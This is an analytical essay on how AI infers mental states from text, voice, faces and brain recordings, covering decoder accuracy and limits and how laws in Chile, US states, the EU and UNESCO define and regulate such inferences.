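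Wiley and colleagues tested whether voice-based depression detectors carry over between pregnant women and people in psychiatric interviews. Pregnant women across the United States recorded themselves and filled in two depression questionnaires. A model trained on 316 of these women did no better than chance (AUC .494), and a model trained on the women's voices fared no better on two sets of psychiatric interviews (.505 and .478). The researchers then tried a published model trained on calls from about 35,000 people, which had reached about .71 on psychiatric interviews. Among the pregnant women, it scored .510 when the labels came from the PHQ-8 and .645 on the same recordings when they came from a version of the Edinburgh scale, a questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers.

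The likely reason is that the PHQ-8 includes questions about tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy changes whether or not a woman is depressed, while the Edinburgh scale concentrates on feelings such as sadness. Wiley and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and their version of the Edinburgh scale used non-standard answer options. A regulator who asked only for an accuracy figure would have received two honestly reported figures, one for each questionnaire.

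### Faces and phones

The case against reading emotions from faces rests on a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. According to Inoshita, the review found no one-to-one correspondence between facial movements and emotions. Horiuchi gives a more exact account, in which facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions but no configuration is a reliable, specific sign of one across contexts. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if most angry people scowl, and a specific one if most people who scowl are angry. But people may be angry with a blank face, or scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes.

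Better cameras and larger models do not remove this problem, because it concerns the link between face and feeling. A system could measure every muscle perfectly and still be unable to determine why a person is frowning. Research with newer methods is consistent with this. Inoshita and a colleague separated two kinds of uncertainty in facial expression recognition. One came from conditions that were absent from the model's training. The other tracked how much annotators disagreed about an expression, and it did not shrink as the data grew.

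Barrett's finding counts against products marketed as detecting a feeling from a single frame. The review does not show that video can reveal nothing. A system that also knows what a person has just said, who is in the room and how that person usually looks has far more to go on than a face alone.

Phones offer data of that more personal kind, without pictures or words. Horiuchi reports that Balliu and colleagues followed a group of people over time and used data that their smartphones collected in the background to predict how the severity of each person's depression would rise and fall. Following changes in one person avoids some of the trouble with comparing strangers. Someone who rarely leaves home may be content, but if a person who used to go out every evening stops, the change may mean something. The approach needs a record of the person's earlier behaviour and moods. The maker of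 a mood-tracking app would have that record, but an insurer assessing a new customer would not.

### Accuracy and the choice of rule

Accuracy has not risen steadily with each generation of models. GPT-5 mini, released in 2025, did worse on interviews than GPT-4 had done on Facebook posts, while an older model did much better after fine-tuning. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also found mixed results in earlier work on personality, ranging from no correlation to correlations of about .5. Accuracy improved most when developers had people's own reports to train on and text in which people talked about themselves.

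A company can obtain both quickly. Slingshot AI needed about 3,100 completed questionnaires, which a platform with millions of users could collect in an afternoon by offering a quiz. If a legislature exempted some kind of inference because it was too weak to matter, one company might make it much stronger within months. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so their figures are better read as a minimum for what such systems can do.

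Ordinary text already seems to reveal at least as much as recordings of voices or faces. The model that used Ash conversations reached an AUC of .88 for depression, while voice models that researchers applied in new settings ranged from about .48 to .71. These results are not directly comparable because the people and the labels differed. A few years of Reddit comments are enough to infer political opinions without any voice or face data.

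The Ash result should also be interpreted with care because its users were telling the app about their mood. A model that reads "I can't sleep and I feel worthless" and estimates a high depression score has mostly summarised what the person disclosed. The user would probably object to the summary reaching an employer or insurer, which a use-based rule can address. By contrast, someone whose vote can be inferred from her comments on science and health has not disclosed it, and she may object to the inference itself, whoever uses it.

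A rule limited to neural data would not cover inferences drawn from text, voice or faces. Under Horiuchi's proposal, the law would apply to a score that marks a job applicant as emotionally unstable, whether it came from a wearable brain sensor or from her old posts. Extra duties would apply if a device were invasive or acted on the brain.

He also warns against calling every such score "mental data", because the name makes a weak guess sound like a fact about someone's mind. If a right protected only true information about a person's mind, an employer could defend itself by showing that its software was wrong. In a workforce where a tenth of people are depressed, that defense would cover most of the alarms, because most would be false.

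## What AI can infer from brain signals

Some brain decoders produce whole sentences or realistic pictures rather than just a score, which makes a weak guess even easier to mistake for a fact. Their accuracy depends mainly on the equipment. Electrodes inside the brain now let paralysed people type with very few errors. A room-sized scanner recovers about six in ten of the words a volunteer types. Consumer headsets are far less accurate than either.

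### How a decoder produces a sentence

Meta's Brain2Qwerty reconstructs what people type from their brain activity. For the original version, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (*Brain-to-Text Decoding*, 2025) recorded 35 volunteers as they typed short Spanish sentences from memory. The researchers knew which key each volunteer pressed and when, so they could train a model to match half-second stretches of signal to letters. A second model revised the letters using the context of the whole sentence, and a simple language model then replaced unlikely strings of letters with likelier ones.

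One of the sentences ended in "los riesgos" ("the risks"). The letter model produced "noa riestii", the sentence model improved this to "los riesgoo", and the language model produced the correct phrase.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a well-known decoder by training a model to predict how one person's brain will respond to any given words. The decoder tests many wordings and keeps the one whose predicted response is closest to the actual recording.

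Both methods need hours of recordings made while someone types, listens or imagines on request, so that researchers know what the decoder should produce. Decoders also tend to get worse over time and transfer poorly to new sessions and new people, as Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech implants.

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the decoder got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the real sentence.

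### Implants and scanners

Implants give the clearest signal because the electrodes sit in the brain. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports on two paralysed people who tried to move their fingers as if typing. The description of the study's public dataset gives a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

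Imagined speech is harder to decode. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked three people with implants to imagine saying sentences without trying to move their mouths. The researchers trained decoders on up to an hour of this inner speech, plus earlier recordings of the same people attempting to speak. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two of the participants, they got between 26% and 54% wrong. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that this was not good enough for conversation, but that later, unpublished trials had gone better.

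Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It needs no surgery and tracks changes from one millisecond to the next. The 2025 version of Brain2Qwerty, Meta's system for decoding typed sentences from brain recordings, got 32% of letters wrong with MEG and 67% with electroencephalography (EEG). For its successor, released in June 2026, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). The new system got 39% of words wrong on average. For the best participant, the figure was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

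Accuracy kept improving as the researchers added data, with no sign of a limit, so longer recordings would probably reduce the errors further. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the system still needs a room-sized scanner and cannot run in real time. But Meta's researchers found that it performed nearly as well with half the sensors, and they hope to use portable sensors that work at room temperature.

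Brain2Qwerty mostly detects the brain's commands to the fingers. When the 2025 version got a letter wrong, it tended to choose a nearby one on the keyboard. Decoding the words a person hears, with no movement to help, is much harder. The lowest word error rate for decoding heard speech without surgery is 88%, according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026).

The Texas decoder uses fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. That flow rises and falls over about ten seconds, so a single brain image can reflect more than 20 words. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues trained the decoder on volunteers who each listened to 16 hours of stories (Freeman, 2023, *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*). It recovers the gist of a new story but seldom the exact words. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder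 wrote "she has not even started to learn to drive". It also recovered the gist of stories that volunteers told silently in their heads, and of silent films they watched.

| Equipment | What the person did | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implant (Jude and colleagues) | Tried to type | 1.6% |
| Implant (Kunz and colleagues) | Imagined saying sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14–33% |
| Implant (Kunz and colleagues) | The same, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26–54% |
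| MEG scanner (Zhang, Levy and colleagues) | Typed sentences | 39% |
| MEG scanner (best result for heard speech) | Listened to speech | 88% |
| fMRI scanner (earlier study) | Not stated; presumably listened to stories | 92–94% |

The fMRI figure comes from The Decoder, which does not name the study, though it is presumably the Texas one. Word error rates count a good paraphrase as many errors, so they understate how well a decoder captures the gist of someone's thoughts. That gist could be enough for an interrogator.

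### Headsets

EEG picks up a weaker and more blurred signal than MEG, even in a laboratory. In one comparison, a decoder tried to identify which recording a volunteer was listening to. The right answer was among its ten best guesses up to 70.7% of the time with MEG and 25.7% with EEG, according to *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026). More data improves EEG decoding, but a lot is needed. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a study by Sato and colleagues, who recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. Their decoder picked the right speech segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, though the reader's jaw and tongue movements may have made the task easier. Attempts to decode inner speech from EEG have been much less successful, even with a vocabulary of five words.

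Consumer headsets usually have fewer electrodes than laboratory caps, and people wear them while moving about, but they can give rough estimates of a person's general state. Drowsiness is the most plausible state to estimate, because the brain's electrical rhythms slow as people fall asleep. Closing the eyes also strengthens a rhythm at the back of the head, which a headset may detect. Attention is harder to measure because developers cannot label it with certainty, as is also true of emotions. Clenching the jaw or frowning produces electrical signals that can swamp those from the brain.

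A headset like the ones Chinese primary schools tried could probably show that a child was falling asleep. Its "focus" score deserves much less trust, and it could not show what the child was thinking about. An employer who wanted to know about employees' moods or politics would learn more from their messages than from a headset.

Inference is easier when an examiner controls what the person sees or hears, because the system only has to recognise a reaction to one statement rather than work out a thought from scratch. Indian police use EEG this way to look for signs that a suspect remembers a crime, but the committee that reviewed the test judged the technology inadequate.

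Buyers should also ask how a vendor tested its product. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of research on imagined pictures, describes a well-known EEG dataset in which volunteers looked at pictures from 40 categories, one category at a time. EEG signals drift slowly, so a decoder could tell when in the session a recording was made and infer the category from that. When other researchers shuffled the pictures, accuracy fell to chance.

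### Imagined pictures

Decoders that reconstruct pictures work similarly to those that write sentences. A model converts an fMRI recording into a rough numerical description of the content, which an image generator uses to draw a matching picture. Neuroscience News' *Brain decoder translates visual thoughts into text* describes a related method, mind captioning, which writes a description of a video that the person is watching or imagining.

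The best results in Zhang, Liang and Zhou's review are 78.3%, from a system called MIRAGE, and 83.2%, from a 2019 study of imagined shapes. In both cases human raters chose which of two images better matched the picture the volunteer had tried to imagine, so guessing would score 50%. The volunteers had memorised the pictures beforehand, cooperated fully and imagined each one several times, and the researchers averaged the recordings. These figures therefore give little idea of how well a decoder would do on a single spontaneous thought from an unwilling person.

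A decoder can score 95% in a two-way test without recovering any detail of a picture beyond its category. Suppose the test uses pictures from ten equally common categories, and the decoder can identify only the category. In nine comparisons out of ten, the wrong picture comes from another category, and the decoder chooses correctly. In the tenth, both pictures come from the same category, so it has to guess and is right half the time.

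Imagined pictures are also harder to decode than pictures people are looking at. MIRAGE's score dropped only from 84% for viewed pictures to 78% for imagined ones, but the score of another system, MindEye2, dropped from 83% to 57%. Both systems learned from brain recordings of people looking at pictures, and researchers then applied them to imagined ones. Zhang, Liang and Zhou suggest that consent forms could state whether researchers may do this, since the volunteers had agreed to an experiment about seeing.

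The review found no study that reconstructed a picture the volunteer had made up and then compared the reconstruction with a target image. Volunteers always recalled something they had seen. The studies therefore leave out much of what people mean by imagination, although the police may be more interested in memories of real events.

### Decoding someone who does not cooperate

Two findings from the 2023 Texas study were reassuring. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, so it could not be used on a stranger. Volunteers could also defeat a decoder trained on their own brain activity by naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story.

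Decoders have since come to need less training data from the person being decoded. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, scanned three people and decoded each one's brain activity using models built from the other two. They recorded the person watching 70 minutes of silent films, which the other two had also watched, and learned how activity in one brain corresponded to activity in the others. They then recorded the person listening to a new story and used those correspondences to convert the recording into a form the other two people's models could decode. Decoding scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. The full study appeared in *Current Biology* in February 2025, according to Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*. Airhart (2025),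 in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, puts the training time at about one hour instead of 16.

MEG researchers are also using data from multiple people. *LibriBrain100* (2026) combined about 80 hours of recordings from one listener with about 40 minutes from each of 32 others. Starting from a model trained on other people's data made up for much of the lack of data from each new person.

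The person still has to lie motionless in a scanner and watch the films, so secret decoding is not yet possible. But a volunteer who agrees to watch silent films might not expect researchers to use the recordings to decode the stories she hears. Tang and Huth make this point and call for new rights and regulations. A law that required consent only to the recording would not protect the volunteer, because she did consent to that. It would have to require consent to each kind of inference.

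The need for cooperation also protects people less from a government than from a company. A prisoner who faces a longer sentence for refusing may well watch the films. She could still disrupt the decoder by naming animals in her head, but an examiner might notice it failing and treat that as a refusal.

People with speech implants have already trained a decoder, and their electrodes stay in place. Kunz and colleagues tested whether a decoder trained only on attempted speech would also detect inner speech. It did so above chance in all three participants, so by cooperating with the device's intended use, they gave it some access to speech they had not tried to produce.

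### Thoughts that nobody meant to express

In most experiments, volunteers think what the researchers ask them to think. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. They showed a participant three arrows, such as up, right, up, and asked her to repeat the directions with a joystick after a pause. Many people would remember such a sequence by saying it silently. The researchers could decode all three directions from a speech area of her brain.

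The researchers checked that they weren't just detecting the participant's plan to move her hand. The signal disappeared when she had to remember only one arrow, which is easy to do without words, and when she saw the sequence as a drawing of connected lines. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect, which appeared only once the movement began.

In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. Nobody told them to count in words, but the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the counting went on. The decoder could output only number words, so it could detect only this specific kind of content.

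The decoder did worse on open-ended thought, producing mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase when participants were asked to think about a favourite food or film quotation. The researchers did not publish the decoded sentences because they could not tell whether these matched what the participants were thinking. They also noted that much private thought may not take the form of words.

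Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* reports that the technology works only if people can turn the general idea of what they want to say into a plan for saying it. A vague worry or a half-formed intention would probably not register. Results also vary greatly between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, an earlier implant study, tested two participants on eight silently spoken words. The decoder was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

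Current decoders can therefore decode private thought when it consists of rehearsed words, but little else. A right to mental privacy would already protect a patient who silently counts or memorises a phone number while a speech implant is running. It would be hard to show that anyone can decode a political opinion from a brain recording, although software can already estimate one from a few years of a person's Reddit comments.

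Decoders may sometimes detect things that the person is not aware of. Zhang, Liang and Zhou cite a study of people who cannot form mental pictures. It found that the part of the brain that first processes vision still held traces of what they had tried to imagine, though the patterns did not match those produced by seeing. Someone could honestly deny having pictured a thing that a decoder had detected, and there would be no outside record to settle the question.

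Implant designers can do a lot to protect private speech. Kunz and colleagues retrained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and it mostly stopped producing output during inner speech while decoding attempted speech just as accurately. For devices meant to decode inner speech, they tried a silent password that unlocks the decoder. In tests with one participant, the system correctly recognised whether she had thought the password 98.75% of the time. These safeguards depend on the manufacturer, and a statute or medical device regulation could require them in a way that a short constitutional clause could not.

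### How much comes from the language model

Brain2Qwerty's 2026 version got 55% of words wrong using only the model that reads the brain signal. Adding the earlier version's simple language model cut this to 43%, and a large language model trained for the task cut it to 39%. The system therefore got roughly 45% of words right without a language model and 61% with the large one. By this rough measure, about three-quarters of the correct words come from the brain signal. The real share may be smaller, because the signal model also learns some patterns in the language from its training sentences.

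The large language model made the words more accurate but the letters less accurate, with 31% of letters wrong against 28% with no language model. When the signal is poor, a large language model still produces a fluent sentence, which may have nothing to do with the real one. One volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader could have told from garbled letters that the decoder had failed, but a fluent sentence about someone falling down the stairs could badly mislead a detective.

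Decoders of heard speech can get help from word timing as well as from language models. Because researchers have the audio, they often give the decoder the start time of each word. The gaps between start times show how long each word lasted, which helps a model guess the words without using brain data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) examined a method that decodes all the words in a sentence together. The method reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for words decoded separately. When the researchers fed it artificial signals unrelated to any brain, they found that much of the gain came from timing. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for both MEG and EEG. The 2026 version of Brain2Qwerty does not get this help because, according to The Decoder,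 it is not given the time of each keypress.

Image generators make a lack of evidence especially hard to notice. Researchers have obtained convincing pictures from scrambled brain data by generating many and keeping the best. MIRAGE's test guarded against this by having raters choose between two pictures from the same system, one based on the real recording and one on a random brain pattern, so the generator's skill could not favour either. This makes the 78.3% more credible as evidence that the system used the brain data, though the limits on whom and what it decoded remain.

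Zhang, Liang and Zhou suggest a way to measure how much of a decoder's result comes from the brain. Researchers would run the decoder on the correct recording, then on a recording of the same person imagining a different picture of the same kind. They would subtract the second score from the first and divide the difference by the first score's margin over chance. Suppose a decoder scores 80% with the correct recording and 65% with the other in a two-way test, where chance is 50%. The difference is 15 points and the margin over chance is 30, so half of the apparent success depends on the particular recording, and the rest could come from knowing the category of picture.

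Nobody has yet validated this measure on independent data, but the underlying check is simple enough for a court to require before considering a decoded sentence or picture. A system's makers would have to show how often it produces equally plausible output from the wrong recording. Of the ten imagery studies that Zhang, Liang and Zhou examined, one reported a control of this kind in full and five in part.

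## Can a legal definition last?

A few words of definition determine whether a law restricts a brain decoder or a personality score. People who prefer ordinary statutes predict that these definitions will go out of date. Several legislatures have now written them, so the prediction can be checked.

In Horiuchi's example, an employer's software scores a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes from a headset in one version and from her writing and old online posts in the other. Horiuchi assumes that everything else is the same, including the accuracy and the decision. The applicant is rejected for the same reason either way, so an employer could avoid a law that covers only the headset by switching to a supplier that analyzes text.

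### Brain activity and neural data

Chile's constitution requires the legislature to protect "brain activity" and "the information derived from it", in the translation used by Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. The word "derived" extends the protection beyond the raw electrical signal, but the article argues that nobody knows how far. When the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, it dealt with stored recordings. The headset also gave users performance metrics and "mental command" features, and the ruling did not specify how the law should treat such scores. The constitutional clause probably covers the headset score in the hiring case, since "derived" would add little if it excluded the first thing software calculates from a recording.

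The score based on past writing is a harder case. A court would probably limit "information derived from brain activity" to information obtained by measuring the brain, because a literal reading would cover everything a person writes, including every letter and shopping list. The applicant's lawyer would do better to rely on another part of the same clause, which requires technological development to respect people's psychological integrity and does not mention where the information comes from.

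American states define neural data more exactly. California's 2024 amendment to its consumer privacy act covers information generated by "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system". Colorado uses almost the same words and adds that a device must be able to process the information. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), which leaves out the peripheral nerves that connect it to the muscles, skin and organs.

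Suppose three companies want to know what someone is typing:

- One decodes the message from her brain with a scanner. All three states would treat the recording as neural data.
- Another uses a wristband that picks up the electrical signals driving her finger muscles, a technique called electromyography (EMG). California and Colorado would probably treat this as neural data, but Connecticut would not.
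- The last installs a program that records which keys she presses. No state would treat this as neural data, although it gives the most accurate copy of the message.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes similar differences across jurisdictions and identifies smartwatches, earbuds and EMG wristbands as problem cases. Nerves help control heart rate, so a smartwatch that measures pulse arguably measures the activity of the peripheral nervous system. If pulse readings count as neural data, millions of people already produce such data, but if they don't, the watch's stress score falls outside the definition even though it estimates a mental state.

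California's legislature also excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information". The exclusion keeps the definition of neural data from covering everything else that privacy law protects, but it means that a score based on the applicant's writing can never count as neural data, however much it reveals. She would still have some rights, including the right to ask to see the score, because California's act treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as ordinary personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

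Two less obvious limits matter more in the hiring case. Horiuchi notes that Colorado placed neural data inside a wider category, biological data, which counts only if somebody uses it or intends to use it to identify a person. The employer already knows who the applicant is and wants to know what she is like, so the headset recording might not count. The privacy acts of Colorado and Connecticut also exclude job applicants, so neither state's definition would help her, even if the employer used the headset. Connecticut's act would be more likely to cover an insurer or a dating app that bought the same score.

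California has since dealt with workplaces separately in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026), which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotions. According to HR Dive, the neural data part excludes what a tool infers from other information, as the 2024 definition does. The emotion part has no such limit. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) explains that the ban covers tools that infer or predict an employee's emotional state, and that surveillance tools include those that collect employees' communications. An employer that used software to score staff emails for anger would therefore break the law from January 2027, even without a sensor.

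The law concerns employees, so an applicant probably cannot use it. It also concerns emotional states, whereas instability is a lasting disposition, so a vendor could argue that its product measures personality. Legislators also narrowed the law before passing it. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version covered inferences from the way people walk. Barnes & Thornburg's account of the final bill does not mention these inferences.

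### Emotions and sensitive information in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A separate article bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. That article does not mention biometric data, so read literally it would cover a program that infers emotions from emails. But in its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban in line with the definition and excludes software that analyses what a text says. Horiuchi points out that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide how to interpret the ban.

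On the Commission's reading, the ban applies to software that infers a worker's frustration from how hard and fast she types an email, because how she types is a behavioural characteristic. It does not apply to software that infers her frustration from the words of the same email, even though the words are often better evidence.

The guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so it might cover the headset version of the hiring case. The label is again a problem, because the Act's introductory text gives anger, sadness and embarrassment as examples of emotions. These are all temporary, whereas emotional instability is a trait. The ban also mentions only emotions, although the definition includes intentions too. An employer who used facial analysis to find out who was planning to resign could therefore reasonably argue that the ban did not apply.

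The Act covers the case more reliably through a rule based on use. AI systems that employers use to evaluate job candidates count as high-risk, whatever data they analyse, so both versions of the score would trigger duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them until 2 December 2027.

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restricts the use of data that reveal certain facts, including political opinions, religious beliefs and health, whatever the source of the data. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this list broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the name received special protection. In 2023 it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information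 is correct, so it also covers a mistaken score.

Whether the instability score receives special protection therefore depends on what it means. "Emotionally unstable" resembles the name of a recognised personality disorder, so a court could easily treat the score as mental health data. A score for low confidence or boredom would probably not qualify. Political views inferred from someone's Reddit comments would clearly qualify, although no American definition of neural data covers them.

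Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to European data protection authorities, an employer can avoid this rule by having a manager approve each rejection only if the manager has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers the relevant data. In another 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells personality scores.

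### UNESCO's wider net

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, has the widest scope of these texts. Paragraph 17 applies the Recommendation's ethical principles to any neural, indirect neural or non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind* (2026) gives eye tracking, heart rate monitoring and facial expression analysis as sources of indirect neural data. Old posts and emails would be non-neural data, so the paragraph covers both versions of the hiring score.

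Paragraph 83 recommends flexible rules that become stricter as risk increases. Paragraphs 85 and 86 recommend that states consider treating all three kinds of data as sensitive. They also address companies that require such data for access to a service, share it without a legal basis or explicit permission, or use it for targeted advertising without consent.

The recommendation can be this broad partly because nobody has to enforce it. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no enforceable prohibitions and is meant to set a common baseline and encourage states to reform their own laws. The article also questions whether consent can protect people much, because they may not understand or control what a system will infer about them. Horiuchi adds that the recommendation contains no test for deciding when a system is covered and does not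 assign duties to particular companies. A state that copied paragraph 17 into a statute would still have to write the test and assign the duties.

The table shows how each text handles the two versions of the score. The last column gives the main obstacle for the applicant.

| Text | Score from a headset | Score from past writing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Probably covered | Probably not | The legislature has to supply detailed rules |
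| Colorado's privacy act | Only if the data serve to identify someone | Not as neural data | Excludes job applicants |
| Connecticut's privacy act | Recording covered, score arguable | Not as neural data | Excludes job applicants |
| California's privacy act | Recording covered, score arguable | Only as ordinary personal information | Gives rights over data but does not ban the score |
| California's AB 1883 | Covered for employees | Covered for employees if instability is an emotional state | Probably excludes applicants |
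| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Covered if instability is an emotion | Not covered, on the Commission's reading | A trait may not be an emotion |
| EU AI Act, recruitment rules | Covered | Covered | Sets duties but no ban, from December 2027 |
| GDPR, special categories | Covered if the score reveals something about health | The same | Depends on what the score means |
| UNESCO recommendation | Covered | Covered | Does not bind anyone |

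### Which words have aged

The oldest definition in European data protection law is also among the broadest. A 1981 Council of Europe treaty defined personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual", and the GDPR, adopted in 2016, uses almost the same words. The definition was written for mainframe computers, but it applies easily to a score from a language model because it names no device or type of record, only a connection between information and a person.

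Lists of sensitive information have needed more revision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave special protection to data about health, politics, religion and a few other matters. By 2016 legislators had added genetic data, sexual orientation and biometric data used for identification. The original entries did not go out of date; a court today has little trouble recognising a political opinion. The list was too short because its drafters could not anticipate what people would later want to protect, such as a DNA profile.

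Definitions that tie protection to a technique have fared worst, and some had gaps from the start. Language models could already estimate people's politics from their posts when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the same year California defined neural data. Opponents of constitutional clauses are therefore right that a definition can fail quickly. But the definitions that failed all described where the data came from. The 1981 definition, which describes something else, shows that a legal definition can last for decades.

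However, the GDPR's definition of personal data covers nearly everything about anyone, so it needs long provisions on exceptions, legal bases and household use to be workable. Legislators have replaced those provisions and may do so again without changing the definition.

### Defining the inference

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers protecting neural data necessary but far from sufficient. Solove, a privacy scholar who earlier doubted that legislators understand technology better than judges, finds many state definitions of neural data too narrow because they leave out the peripheral nervous system. Adding it would not solve the larger problem, which is that AI can learn a great deal about people's mental activity from other data, including data about their bodies. Solove concludes that privacy of the mind requires a radical change in how the law regulates personal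 data in general.

If the source is the wrong place to draw the line, legislators could draw it at the inference. Horiuchi proposes a rule that applies when three elements are present:

1. Technology produces or substantially shapes some representation of a person, such as a score, a label, a ranking or an alert.
2. Somebody presents or uses it as evidence of how the person thinks, feels, remembers, intends or decides, or of their psychological character.
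3. The representation can be linked to an identifiable person.

The rule covers a product that works as a measure of someone's state of mind, even if the vendor calls the output "engagement" or "risk" and even if the output is false. Horiuchi insists that applying the rule to a score does not make the score valid, so a court could hold that the rule covers a score and then exclude the score from evidence as worthless.

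A company that designs a system to draw out signs of depression, for instance by choosing which questions a chatbot asks, has to justify the design before the system produces any score. Producing a score adds duties on access, correction and transfer, and using it adds more. Horiuchi wants each score to come with a record of how the system obtained it, including the task, the setting and whether the person cooperated. No one could then present a decoder calibrated in a clinic to an employer without showing that it works on job applicants.

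Seven questions determine how strict the duties are:

1. Are the three elements present?
2. Does the system act on the person in a closed loop, without consent? (In a closed loop the system's estimate directly controls what it does next, such as stimulating the brain, and no human makes an independent decision in between.)
3. Is the inference or its use hidden from the person?
4. Does it feed into a major decision, for instance about a job, a loan or a police investigation?
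5. Would refusing cost the person something important, with no equivalent alternative?
6. Is there a reason for extra care, such as an implant, constant monitoring or a vulnerable person?
7. Could a mistaken intervention cause serious harm that is difficult to reverse?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the scheme does not cover the system. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the practice is presumed to be prohibited, provided the loop can affect something substantial such as movement, treatment or an important choice. Hidden inference and disadvantages for refusing (questions 3 and 5) also lead to prohibition, but only if the score concerns a core attribute and either feeds into a major decision or is used to manipulate the person. Core attributes include mental health, political and religious commitments, intentions and some especially sensitive personality traits.

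Everything else falls into one of three tiers. Tier 3 covers major decisions, cases where refusing has serious consequences, and serious risks of harm. It requires validation for the actual use, independent review and a way to contest the result. Employers must also offer an alternative without mental-state inference where feasible. Tier 2 covers the situations in question 6 and requires measures such as renewable permission and tests of how well the system works for different groups. Tier 1 requires a plain explanation, notice and deletion on request.

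Horiuchi places both versions of the hiring score in Tier 3 because each feeds into a decision about a job. That result depends on favourable assumptions about the employer. An applicant who refuses the assessment is usually no longer considered, which seems to make the answer to question 5 "yes". If emotional instability is also a core attribute, the score would be presumptively prohibited. Secret scoring would be prohibited too, and an employer can score someone's old posts in secret much more easily than it can put a headset on her without her noticing. The scheme could therefore treat the score from writing more severely than the headset score, the reverse of most laws in the table.

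The hiring case also shows how much depends on the term "core attribute". The scheme was built around this case, yet it is still uncertain whether the scheme bans it or only regulates it. Horiuchi concedes that the thresholds are provisional and untested. A regulator could clarify the term with examples after a year or two of complaints.

### Ordinary conversation and personalisation

People constantly infer what others think, and software now does this too. A law that covers every inference about a mental state might regulate a friend who remarks that someone looks tired, or a music service that detects that a listener likes sad songs.

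Horiuchi answers by excluding judgments that people make without technical help, and personalisation based only on what a user chose or did. The music service can keep recommending sad songs, but the rule applies if it labels the listener "low mood" and passes the label to advertisers. The rule covers a spelling checker only if it builds a personality profile from the user's mistakes, and a heart monitor only if it uses the pulse to estimate anxiety. A system is not covered merely because it is able to infer such things.

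These exclusions answer most of the objection, but office software is still a hard case. Suppose an assistant summarises a meeting and writes that Maria seemed doubtful about the budget. All three elements are present, because software produced the statement, it concerns what Maria thinks, and it names her. If her manager had written the same sentence unaided, the rule would not apply.

The difference is defensible because software can produce such notes about every employee in every meeting and keep them searchable for years. The duties for a harmless summary would also be light, but they would still be a burden if they applied to millions of documents a day, and people would soon ignore the notices, as they ignore requests to accept cookies. A sensible statute would exempt summaries of what someone openly said, and perhaps notes that nobody keeps or uses to assess a person.

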